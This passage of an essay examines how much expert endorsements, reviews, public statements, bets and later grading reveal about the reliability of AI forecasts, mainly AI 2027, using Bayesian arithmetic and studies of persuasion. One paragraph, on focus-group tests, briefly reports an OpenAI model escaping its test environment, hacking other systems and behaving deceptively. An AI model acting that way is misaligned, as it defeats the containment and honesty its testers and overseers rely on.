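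Reviewers can make correlated errors because they read the same newsletters or trust the same few people. Organisers can also cause correlated errors by giving everyone the same wrong figure, as the AI Digest did with its starting revenue. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel told respondents that AI assisted 2% of American working hours, but a later version of the source raised this to 4.1%. Anyone who multiplied 2% by the growth they expected would have forecast about half of what they meant.

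Adding reviewers from a second community helps more than adding more from the first. Suppose ten reviewers come from AI safety and ten from the semiconductor industry, and their errors correlate at r = 0.3 within each group but not between groups. Each group is then equivalent to 2.7 independent reviewers, so the twenty are equivalent to 5.4, compared with 3 if all twenty came from one community. But groups with unrelated errors are hard to find. In Murphy and colleagues' study, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, and the median expert, the superforecasters and the public all underestimated AI progress on the same tests. A difference in profession is therefore weak evidence that errors are independent.

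Prieto's article mentions an earlier Metaculus series in which leading forecasters and AI safety specialists answered together. They scored 1.77 on numerical questions, against 0.70 for the later, open tournament. Higher scores are better, and zero is no better than treating every answer in the range as equally likely. The questions were different and there were only 11 of them, so the gap may not be due to the mixture of people. An author with a few dozen resolved questions could check reviewers' past errors more directly, by seeing which reviewers tend to miss in the same direction. Two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

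## What an endorsement tells a reader

Reviewers who share some of the same errors can still improve a forecast a little if the authors collect and average their estimates. An endorser supplies no estimate, so an endorsement matters only as evidence of the report's quality. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the endorser would have been to recommend the report if it were bad.

### How many people the authors asked

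Bayes' rule gives the effect of any piece of evidence on the odds that a claim is true:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is the probability of seeing it if the report is reliable, divided by the probability of seeing it if the report is unreliable. Suppose a reader gives a new report a 20% chance of being reliable, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose any expert would endorse a reliable report with probability 15% and an unreliable one with probability 5%. If the authors asked one expert, who said yes, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to 43%.

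Suppose the authors asked 100 experts and printed only the endorsements. Even if the report is unreliable, the chance that at least one expert endorsed it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If it is reliable, the chance is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.006, so a reader who knows only that somebody endorsed the report should still put the chance that it is reliable at about 20%.

A reader who also knows how many experts said yes can learn much more. If k of n experts endorsed the report and each decided independently, the likelihood ratio is

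(0.15/0.05)ᵏ × (0.85/0.95)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each endorsement multiplies the odds by 3, and each refusal multiplies them by about 0.89.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the report is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The authors asked one expert, who endorsed it | 3 | 43% |
| At least one of 100 endorsed it | 1.006 | 20% |
| Exactly 5 of 100 endorsed it | 0.006 | 0.2% |
| Exactly 10 of 100 endorsed it | 2.7 | 40% |
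| Exactly 15 of 100 endorsed it | 1,100 | 99.6% |

An unreliable report would get five endorsements on average if its authors asked a hundred people, though five look respectable on a cover. Fifteen endorsements are evidence for the report if the authors asked up to 163 people, and evidence against it if they asked more.

Even a demanding expert's endorsement can be weak evidence if the authors asked many people. Suppose a famous scientist would endorse only 1% of unreliable reports and 6% of reliable ones. Their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 6 if the authors asked nobody else. If the authors asked 20 equally demanding people and the reader knows only that at least one agreed, the ratio falls to 3.9. With 100 people, it falls to 1.6. A reader therefore learns more from the number of people asked than from the names of those who agreed.

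The figure of 1,100 also assumes that the experts decided independently. Suppose instead that the hundred experts consist of 20 groups of five close colleagues, and each group always decides as one. Fifteen endorsements then come from three of the 20 groups, and the likelihood ratio is 3³ × (0.85/0.95)¹⁷, or about 4, the fifth root of 1,100. The average correlation between two experts in this example is only 0.04. If it were 0.3, the hundred experts would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and the same reasoning would give a ratio of roughly 1.3.

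AI Futures Project writes that hundreds of people reviewed the text of *AI 2027* and that some of them agreed to be thanked by name. The list has 79 names, but it shows only that these people read a draft and agreed to be thanked. One of them, Steve Newman, later argued that the report was a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. The front page has one recommendation, from Yoshua Bengio, but doesn't give the number of people the group asked for one. Bengio's recommendation is mild evidence for the report if the group asked only him, and evidence against it if dozens of others declined.

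### What the endorsers put their names to

These ratios apply only if an endorser vouches for the report's reliability, and many endorsers vouch for something else. Bengio begins his recommendation on the AI Futures Project website, "I highly recommend reading this scenario-type prediction", and says it is about how AI "could" transform the world in a few years. He adds that "nobody has a crystal ball" but that such scenarios can draw attention to important questions and show what emerging risks might lead to.

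Bengio vouches for the importance of AI 2027 and, by using the word "could", for the possibility of rapid change. He doesn't say whether 2027 is a likely date, although AI 2027 gives predictive accuracy as its goal. A footnote to the quotation on the front page lists his credentials, including that he is the world's most-cited computer scientist. Someone who thought the date was wrong by 20 years could have written the same two sentences, so they are almost no evidence about the date (their likelihood ratio is close to 1).

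A reader who takes an endorsement of *AI 2027* to mean that the scenario will probably come true is more confident than its authors, who did not present 2027 as the expected date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a more readable style, suggested thinking of it as the 80th percentile of speed, meaning that events have about a one in five chance of moving at least that fast.

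Other readers recommended the text while openly disagreeing with it. *Review: AI 2027*, in Inference Magazine, recommends reading the full scenario but expects slower progress than *AI 2027* forecasts. Bayesian Investor's blog post *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025) is unusual in addressing accuracy. It expects the scenarios to prove "moderately wrong, but close enough to be scary", and few people to make significantly more accurate forecasts. Anyone can check that opinion at the end of the decade by comparing *AI 2027* with rival forecasts.

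Public statements on AI risk cover even less of what a forecast contains. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They agreed that the problem is important and that extinction is a real possibility, but the sentence gives no probability or date. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, describes dramatically different views of the risk among prominent researchers.

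The organisers of the AI extinction statement wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the most severe risks seriously, and did not present it as a forecast. The list of names is good evidence that many experts do, especially since the organisers verified the signers by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But it includes only people who agreed, so it can't show what share of experts agree.

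The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. The introduction mentions that many leading companies aim to build it within a decade, but the signers don't say whether they expect the companies to succeed, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could sign.

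Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the petition's launch, among them five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. The count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 signatures from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. In a comment the organisers published in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Prince Harry wrote that the future of AI should serve humanity. That is a judgment about what people should want, and no future event could prove it wrong. The total is an impressive sign of public feeling, but there is no count of the people who read the petition without signing it.

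### Praise from people with a reason to object

An endorsement is stronger evidence if the endorser would normally be inclined to criticise. Suppose a friend of the authors would praise a reliable report with probability 60% and an unreliable one with probability 50%. The friend's praise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If a sceptic would praise a reliable report with probability 20% and an unreliable one with probability 5%, the sceptic's praise is much rarer but has a likelihood ratio of 4.

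Kokotajlo has named two such readers of *AI 2027*, Gary Marcus and Dean W. Ball, and said both liked the draft. Marcus doubts that very capable AI is coming soon. Kokotajlo said Ball was closer to the camp that wants AI to advance faster and, at least until recently, had expected very capable AI to arrive later than Kokotajlo did.

With the invented figures above, praise from two independent sceptics would have a likelihood ratio of 16 if no other sceptics read the draft. If ten read it and Kokotajlo mentioned two who liked it, the reader learns only that at least two of the ten did, and the ratio is about 7.

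That would still be strong evidence, but several things weaken it. Kokotajlo relayed the praise, and he had a reason to remember it favourably. Marcus campaigns for regulating AI, so he had some reason to welcome a story in which unregulated AI goes badly wrong. Ball's praise is more surprising, but he expected a later date, so he was presumably praising something other than the date.

*AI 2027* opens by citing predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI will arrive within five years. These companies raise money from investors who hope the predictions are right, so their leaders have an interest in making them and might do so whether or not they are right. The AI Futures Project anticipated this objection and warned in a footnote that dismissing the predictions as hype would be a grave mistake.

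The same three people's signatures on the 2023 statement are harder to interpret. A chief executive who publicly links the company's product with extinction invites regulation, which is against the company's interest, but the warning also makes the product sound extraordinarily powerful.

### Reputation as a reason to hold back

Economists have shown that people who care about their reputation for accuracy often won't tell the truth. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who has private information, makes a report, and later faces an audience that compares the report with what happened. The expert wants to seem well informed, and typically does best by not reporting the information truthfully.

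Suppose everybody thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, and then an adviser sees a private clue suggesting that it will. Good advisers' clues are right 80% of the time and poor advisers' clues 50% of the time. Half of advisers are good, but nobody, including the advisers, knows which. On average, then, clues are right 65% of the time, so this one should raise the adviser's own estimate from 10% to 17%.

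In 2030 the audience will judge the adviser. If it takes the adviser's words at face value, a correct answer will raise its belief that the adviser is good from 50% to 62%, and a wrong answer will lower it to 29%. The adviser can work out what to expect from each answer:

- saying "yes": 0.17 × 62% + 0.83 × 29%, or about 34%
- saying "no": 0.83 × 62% + 0.17 × 29%, or about 56%

The adviser says "no" and keeps the clue private. An adviser whose clue pointed to "no" would say the same, so the audience learns nothing from the answer. If the adviser were judged by Brier score instead, the best answer would be the adviser's honest estimate, 17%.

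The pressure is weaker when people are unsure of the answer to begin with. If everyone had started at 50%, the same adviser would expect a reputation of 50% after an honest "yes" and 40% after a "no", and so would do better by being honest. Forecasts of distant AI milestones may be uncertain enough for this to apply, but much depends on the audience. If readers already expect AGI within a few years, an early date is the safe answer, and an expert with evidence for a late one has a reason to keep quiet.

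In an earlier version of the theory, *Professional Advice* (2002), Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the audience can distinguish at most two messages, however many the expert could choose from. The expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. A public recommendation is about as coarse, since a reader can tell that Bengio was favourable but not whether he thought the scenario was 5% or 50% likely.

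*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) reports a laboratory test of the theory in which people behaved less honestly than it required. One participant saw private information about an uncertain event and sent a message to another, who learned the outcome and then judged how well informed the sender was. Senders often misreported their information even in games where honesty could have been a stable strategy. The judges had trouble working out what the senders were doing. They also reacted more strongly to correct messages in the games where senders were more likely to misreport, which is the opposite of what the theory recommends.

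In a simpler game with computerised judges, senders learned to tell the truth if the event was highly uncertain and the judges took messages at face value. Newswise reports that Nunnari advises judging experts by how accurate they turn out to be, not just by their advice. That is hard to do when an endorsement contains nothing readers can check.

### How much endorsements change people's minds

Researchers have mostly tested the effect of telling people that many scientists agree, because governments and campaigners use such messages to communicate about climate change. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, a single message about the scientific consensus changed people's idea of what scientists think by 0.55 standard deviations, but changed their own belief in the fact the scientists agreed on by only 0.12. The first change would move someone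 from the middle of the population to about the 71st percentile, and the second to about the 55th.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found that, among 10,527 people, a message about the consensus reduced misperceptions of it by 0.47 standard deviations and raised beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but had no direct effect on support for public action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) examines a theory that explains these results, in which people first correct their idea of what scientists think, then change their own beliefs and worries by smaller amounts, and these smaller changes together predict whether they support action.

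A figure such as "97% of climate scientists" shows how many experts disagree, which a list of endorsers does not. It therefore deserves more weight, but the experiments suggest that it changes people's beliefs only slightly. This may be partly because people also use the figure to judge the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with a nationally representative American sample of 2,545, starts from this idea. Someone who suspects that scientists follow one another could treat near-unanimity as a sign of conformity, much as a statistician would lower the effective number of endorsers whose opinions are not independent.

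The evidence on AI is newer and less clear. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research. As in the climate studies, the effect was indirect. The messages raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree, which made them more favourable and hopeful.

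*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that communication centred on existential risk, including the 2023 statement, has not mobilised people for long. In its test with 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test compared topics, so it can't show how much the experts' names helped or harmed the warnings.

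The closest thing to a test of named warnings is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. Focus groups recorded their reactions as they listened to arguments for regulating AI. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three names with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

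Focus groups are small, and the two scripts differed in other ways. For example, the August version admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. But the result makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. Listeners who distrust technology executives can easily imagine them issuing the same warnings even if the danger were invented, but would find it much harder to explain away an incident that actually happened.

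Hearing someone argue a case at length can have a larger effect, at least on a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who chose to attend a book event at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the few self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

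The researchers report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the newcomers. That figure would fit nine people raising their estimates and none lowering them, which a fair coin would produce once in 2⁹ = 512 tries. It measures how unlikely such a rise would be by chance. A reader who wants to know whether the risk is 70% needs a different ratio, because a good speaker can raise an audience's estimate whether or not the danger is real. The study also had no comparison group that attended a different event.

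None of these experiments showed some people an AI forecast with a famous person's endorsement and others the same forecast without it. Such an experiment would be cheap to run and would directly measure how much credibility an endorsement adds.

### Attention and risk to the endorser

The best argument for endorsements is that they help readers choose what to read, since nobody has time to read everything. Suppose that one report in five is worth reading carefully, and that experts recommend the good ones three times as often as the others. A report picked at random has a 20% chance of being good. If one expert was asked about the report and recommended it, the chance is 43%. That improvement is useful when a bad choice wastes only an evening, but a 43% chance that a report is good would be a poor reason to change careers or draft a law.

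Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2027*, normally avoids podcasts but appeared on one to promote the scenario, hoping "my celebrity will get people to pay attention" to Kokotajlo. He compared himself to a Hollywood actor who joins an aid expert to talk about a famine. Nobody expects the actor to have checked the expert's figures. According to AI Futures Project, 166,000 people watched the interview within a few weeks, though many might have watched without him.

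Supporters of endorsements also point out that a named endorser, unlike an anonymous reader, has a reputation to lose, but the size of the risk depends on the wording. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, Bengio's recommendation will look no worse, since it was about important questions and possible effects. An endorser who gave the scenario a 40% chance of coming true would risk much more and tell the reader much more. Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory implies that people who worry about their reputations will tend to avoid such statements.

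A bet forces people to be more precise. The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against *AI 2027* and announced two wagers within weeks. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, which makes sense only if he thought he was at least 50% likely to be right. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021. He wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense only if he was at least 89% sure. The writer who announced the bets thought that even at these odds the group was "basically giving money away to Jan". A panel drawn from a list that includes Philip Tetlock, Zvi Mowshowitz and the leading AI systems of the day will judge Kulveit's bet in April 2028.

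## Scoring forecasts after the event

Forecasts written as stories are hard to score. Whoever judges Kulveit's bet in April 2028 will have to decide which of two stories came closer to the truth, and the announcement gives no rule for measuring that. When FutureSearch looked back at *AI 2027* after a year, its writer had no way to measure how many details were right or how close they were, and compared passages with the news instead.

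One of those comparisons shows why graders need to set a rule before the event. In *AI 2027*, people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defense secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch's writer saw the same political logic in both. A stricter grader would call the prediction a miss, because the event affected a company instead of individuals and came 15 months early. A rule written in April 2025 would have ruled out one of these verdicts.

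Claims also need dates and definite terms. *AI 2027* has companies "frequently" updating their models by late 2025. A reader who took this to mean daily or weekly retraining gave the prediction a B or B minus in a comment on the AI Futures Project's site. The reply was, fairly, that the story puts that kind of continual learning in early 2027. Authors know best what they meant, but they have a reason to prefer the kinder reading, so it helps if someone else does the grading.

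### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded what *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves, and asked how fast the world was moving through their story. A "pace of progress" of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For a level that the world has since reached, this amounts to

pace = months the story took to reach it / months the world took

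OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in early April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so it moved at between a third and a half of the story's pace. The story's authors put the figure for valuation at 44%.

| Prediction | Story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
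| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (72% at the start) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The revenue forecast in *AI 2027* looks better when compared with the forecasts from volunteers that Epoch AI analysed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It was about 10% too low for one company, while the volunteers underestimated the combined revenue of three companies by almost half. Both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

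The grading covered 15 numerical predictions. Progress on them averaged 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had mostly kept to schedule. The authors thought this gave computing power too much weight as a sign of AI progress, so they averaged within each category and then across categories. Different versions of this method gave 58% to 66%, and the authors settled on roughly 65%.

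Weighting can change the score substantially, as these invented figures show. Suppose the seven computing predictions average 0.95 and the other eight average 0.575. The mean of all 15 is (7 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.575)/15 = 0.75. If five categories are instead weighted equally, with computing as one and the other four averaging 0.575, the score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.575 = 0.65. The authors chose the method that made their record look worse, so the choice wasn't self-serving. But they hadn't fixed the method beforehand, and Lifland later wrote that he had been unsure how best to handle one of the measures.

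That measure was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. It scored 17%, which the blog Second Thoughts first took to mean that uplift was 17% of what the forecasters had predicted. Kokotajlo explained in the comments that uplift had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point. The forecasters had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

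Suppose the story has uplift rising steadily from 10% to 30%, while the true figure rises from 2% to 12%. The story reached 12% a tenth of the way through, so the pace is 0.1, even though uplift rose half as many points as forecast. This was an error, but mainly in the estimate of uplift at the time of the forecast. By November 2026 the authors judged that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the story, so a measure with one of the worst grades in February had moved ahead of schedule within nine months.

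### From a pace to a date

In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. The authors then divided those months by the pace to forecast new dates.

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
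| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors gave late 2027 to mid-2029 for a pace of 65%. They then moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on. That range started before Kokotajlo's median at the time for full coding automation (2029) and well before Lifland's (the early 2030s). Averaging categories instead of single predictions can therefore move the forecast date of superintelligence by more than a year.

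A larger problem is that the calculation assumes one pace for the whole story. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that being right about the first does not imply being right about the second. The blog had similarly argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who doubt it make the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland disagreed because he expects plenty of earlier evidence, though he worries that people won't interpret it carefully enough to change their minds. The blog's writer then softened the claim, saying that the predictions do not differ much.

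### The August regrading and outside trackers

In August 2026 AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario. It used 75% as its working figure, which would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. Some of the rise in the estimate reflects real events. According to Lifland's comments on Second Thoughts, by the spring revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up with it.

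But the method had also changed. The authors dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among their clearest misses, and split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Without a score for the same predictions under both methods, a reader can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to 75% came from faster progress.

The largest error in August was the forecast of public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it. They think AI has plainly become more prominent and wonder whether they should have chosen another measure. They may be right, but replacing a measure after it fails can make almost any prediction look correct. They also counted the story's account of mid-2026 as a miss. In that account, the Chinese government merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power.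 Kokotajlo gave the exercise little weight and moved his forecast for the automated coder only one month earlier because of it.

Outsiders have reached broadly similar grades. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the story had placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described reality as one month behind. The story was less than five months old at the end of August, so reality took about six months to cover five. That is a pace of about 83%, closer to 65% than a one-month delay might suggest.

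*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the AI 2027 project, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. Its maker counts the first three groups together, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. The same 27 make up 61% of the predictions if the ones not yet testable are left out, and 87% if the "emerging" ones are left out as well.

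Most of the capability milestones on the tracker were arriving later than predicted, while several about security and government came earlier. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before an AI system in the story acquired comparable skills. The tracker's agreement with the AI Futures Project's grades is not independent confirmation, because the tracker's maker uses those grades as one reference point.

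### Two records that are hard to compare

Most forecasters keep no record of how their forecasts turned out. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with predictions for the next 12 months, which are graded a year later with a published reason for each verdict. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. The 2025 predictions had the lowest rate of full hits, two out of ten, but five others were partial hits.

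Whether 33 hits out of 69 is good depends on how hard the questions were. If a well-informed outsider would have given each prediction a 20% chance, the expected number of hits is about 14, and 33 is remarkable. At 50%, the expected number is 34 or 35, and 33 is no evidence of skill. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is plausible, but they gave no probabilities or outside estimates, so they have not controlled for difficulty.

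*AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lets readers vote on nine open predictions, which may begin to supply the missing data. If the site keeps the votes cast before each outcome is known, the share of voters who expected an event could serve as a rough measure of its difficulty. If 30% of voters expected an event, a forecaster who predicted it would score 0.7 points for a hit and −0.3 for a miss, so a forecaster no better than the voters would end up near zero. Some predictions will still be hard to score because of their wording. Anyone can check whether Visa or Mastercard has introduced a rule on purchases made by AI agents, but it is much less clear who will establish that "an agent" has halved its failure rate after a month of work for customers.

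Many of the report's misses later came true. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. The authors graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The AI Futures Project's method would have given the forecast a pace of about 0.25. A company deciding where to build a factory might value that forecast highly, while a trader with a one-year contract would have lost money on it.

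*Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A scorecard compiled two years later, and discussed by readers of Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026), graded eight of the essay's main claims. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too distant to grade. The "on track" grades are themselves forecasts, because those claims have yet to run their course, so only the "wrong" grade appears final.

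Aschenbrenner's missed forecast was that open-source models would fade while American companies' secret methods gave them a lasting lead. By mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone could download were about three to six months behind the best models. The grader admitted that Aschenbrenner was right on a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay proprietary, but chose the broader reading because the essay's case for locking down AI laboratories depended on it. The grader also recorded that a gap of more than about 18 months, lasting for two generations of models, would reopen the verdict. The grader set this condition late, after the first verdict, but it still constrains the next one.

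Harris graded the essay in March 2026 and considered revenue its clearest miss, because it predicted $100 billion a year and the actual figure was about $60 billion at most. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. If the prediction covers the companies' combined revenue, a grader in July would have called it roughly right.

### Bets with named judges

A bet forces two people to settle the terms before the event. Kulveit's bet with AI Futures Project makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure of winning. The group stands to gain $800 or lose $100. If p is its probability that *AI 2027* will prove at least as accurate as the 2021 scenario, its expected gain is

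800p − 100(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 1/9, or 11.1%. The group therefore need only think that its report has a better than one in nine chance of matching the earlier one. Someone who put that chance at 15% would still expect to gain $35.

The bet shows only that one side puts the chance above 11% and the other below it, and even that is uncertain when the stakes are small. If Kokotajlo privately thought the chance was 5%, he would expect to lose $55, a modest price for publicity. *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* (2025) advised people betting against the group to raise the stakes, use a legal template and bet on doom itself instead of individual benchmarks. The group complained that most of the bets people offered came down to whether AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028, which means a single outcome would settle ten such bets.

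The choice of judge matters most where the terms are vague. Guillermo Rauch, the software executive who will judge the group's bet with Basch, has to decide whether an AI system counts as a superhuman coder. Kulveit's judges have to compare two whole stories. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a panel with "broad discretion" to decide what AI can do by the end of 2027. The panel may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system to do it, and no published statistic could settle whether such a task is feasible.

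*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet at the other extreme, which hardly needs a judge. One person stakes $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 against another's $25,000, so the break-even probability is 5/30, or 16.7%. A crash means at least two of the following: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. The drawback of such clear criteria is that a fall in share prices that ruined many investors would not count unless revenue also collapsed.

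The AI 2027 website also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and at least $250 to anyone who substantially changes the authors' minds. These payments reward people within weeks for checking whether the forecast is sound, while the bets reward accuracy years later.

### One good record among many forecasters

*AI 2027* had a large audience partly because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been right before. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) forecast AI developments year by year, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. When Astral Codex Ten introduced the new scenario, it summed up the old one as "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. The old scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

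*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) is a more systematic grading of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. It judged 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct and seven wrong. The share that was fully correct fell as the predictions looked further ahead, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, much as the State of AI Report's predictions have been more accurate on research and industry than on geopolitics and investment.

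Unlike the State of AI Report, this grader scored difficulty, from 1 for what everyone already knew to 5 for a prediction with no trend to go on. The grader multiplied each prediction's score for correctness, from 0 to 2, by its difficulty. The average was 3.37, against 2.50 for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov on the same scale, although Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Rating difficulty in 2025 is also unreliable, because it is hard to remember how strange a claim sounded in 2021. A language model graded the predictions too, but its correctness scores differed from the human's by 0.75 on average, and it scored a prediction for 2030 even though that year had not yet come.

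Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who said he had reasoned from what existing technology made possible next and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Kokotajlo had expected far more AI propaganda and a quicker end to the chip shortage. He had also underestimated the number of regular chatbot users, predicting hundreds of millions in 2026 when the number had already passed a billion.

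Luck matters more when many people are forecasting. Suppose that 200 people each published a five-year AI scenario in 2021, and that ten of them were skilled enough to have a 30% chance of an impressive result, while the other 190 had a 3% chance. On average, the skilled forecasters would produce three impressive scenarios and the rest would produce 5.7. By 2026 people would remember only those eight or nine authors, and only about a third of them would be skilled. Even if none of the 200 had any skill, the chance of at least one impressive scenario would be 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or 99.8%.

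An author with a good record is still more likely than others to do well next time. In this example, an author picked at random has a 4% chance of writing an impressive scenario next time, and one who has already written one has a 12% chance. That threefold increase is a good reason to read the author's second scenario, but not enough to assume that it will come true.

Nobody knows how many people wrote comparable scenarios in 2021. If only a handful did, luck is a less likely explanation for Kokotajlo's accuracy. His 35 predictions are also a better test than one correctly predicted date, though many of them depended on one insight, that language models would keep improving as companies made them larger.

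*AI 2027* is a cleaner test because readers knew whose forecasts to follow before the outcome. In the example, a second impressive scenario would raise the chance that its author is skilled from 34% to 84%. The real increase would be smaller, because someone who simply expected AI to advance quickly could do well both times without finer judgment. Anyone who thinks luck played a large part in the first scenario's success would expect the second to be less accurate, as Kulveit has bet it will be.

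## A review process that would be informative

Authors who plan the review before anyone reads the draft can spare their graders the task Kulveit's judges face and avoid most of the other problems that have weakened past reviews. The table lists eight steps in order, with the failure each one is meant to prevent and the support for it.

| Step | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and date the draft forecasts | Outsiders can't tell what review changed | Makes measurement possible |
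| 2. Collect reviewers' estimates before they see the authors' | Anchoring, and praise that hides disagreement | Experiments and arithmetic |
| 3. Name a checker for the code, the data and each key parameter, and try extreme inputs | Everyone assumes that somebody else looked | One case, one experiment |
| 4. Plant a few known errors | Nobody knows how many errors remain | Experiments, for measuring only |
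| 5. Pay critics who disagree and print their replies | Authors judge their own answers | A few cases |
| 6. Report who was asked and what they read | Names without a denominator | Arithmetic |
| 7. Publish the forecasts from before and after review | Nobody can score the review | Makes measurement possible |
| 8. Fix scoring dates and an outside grader | Kind readings of vague claims | A few cases |

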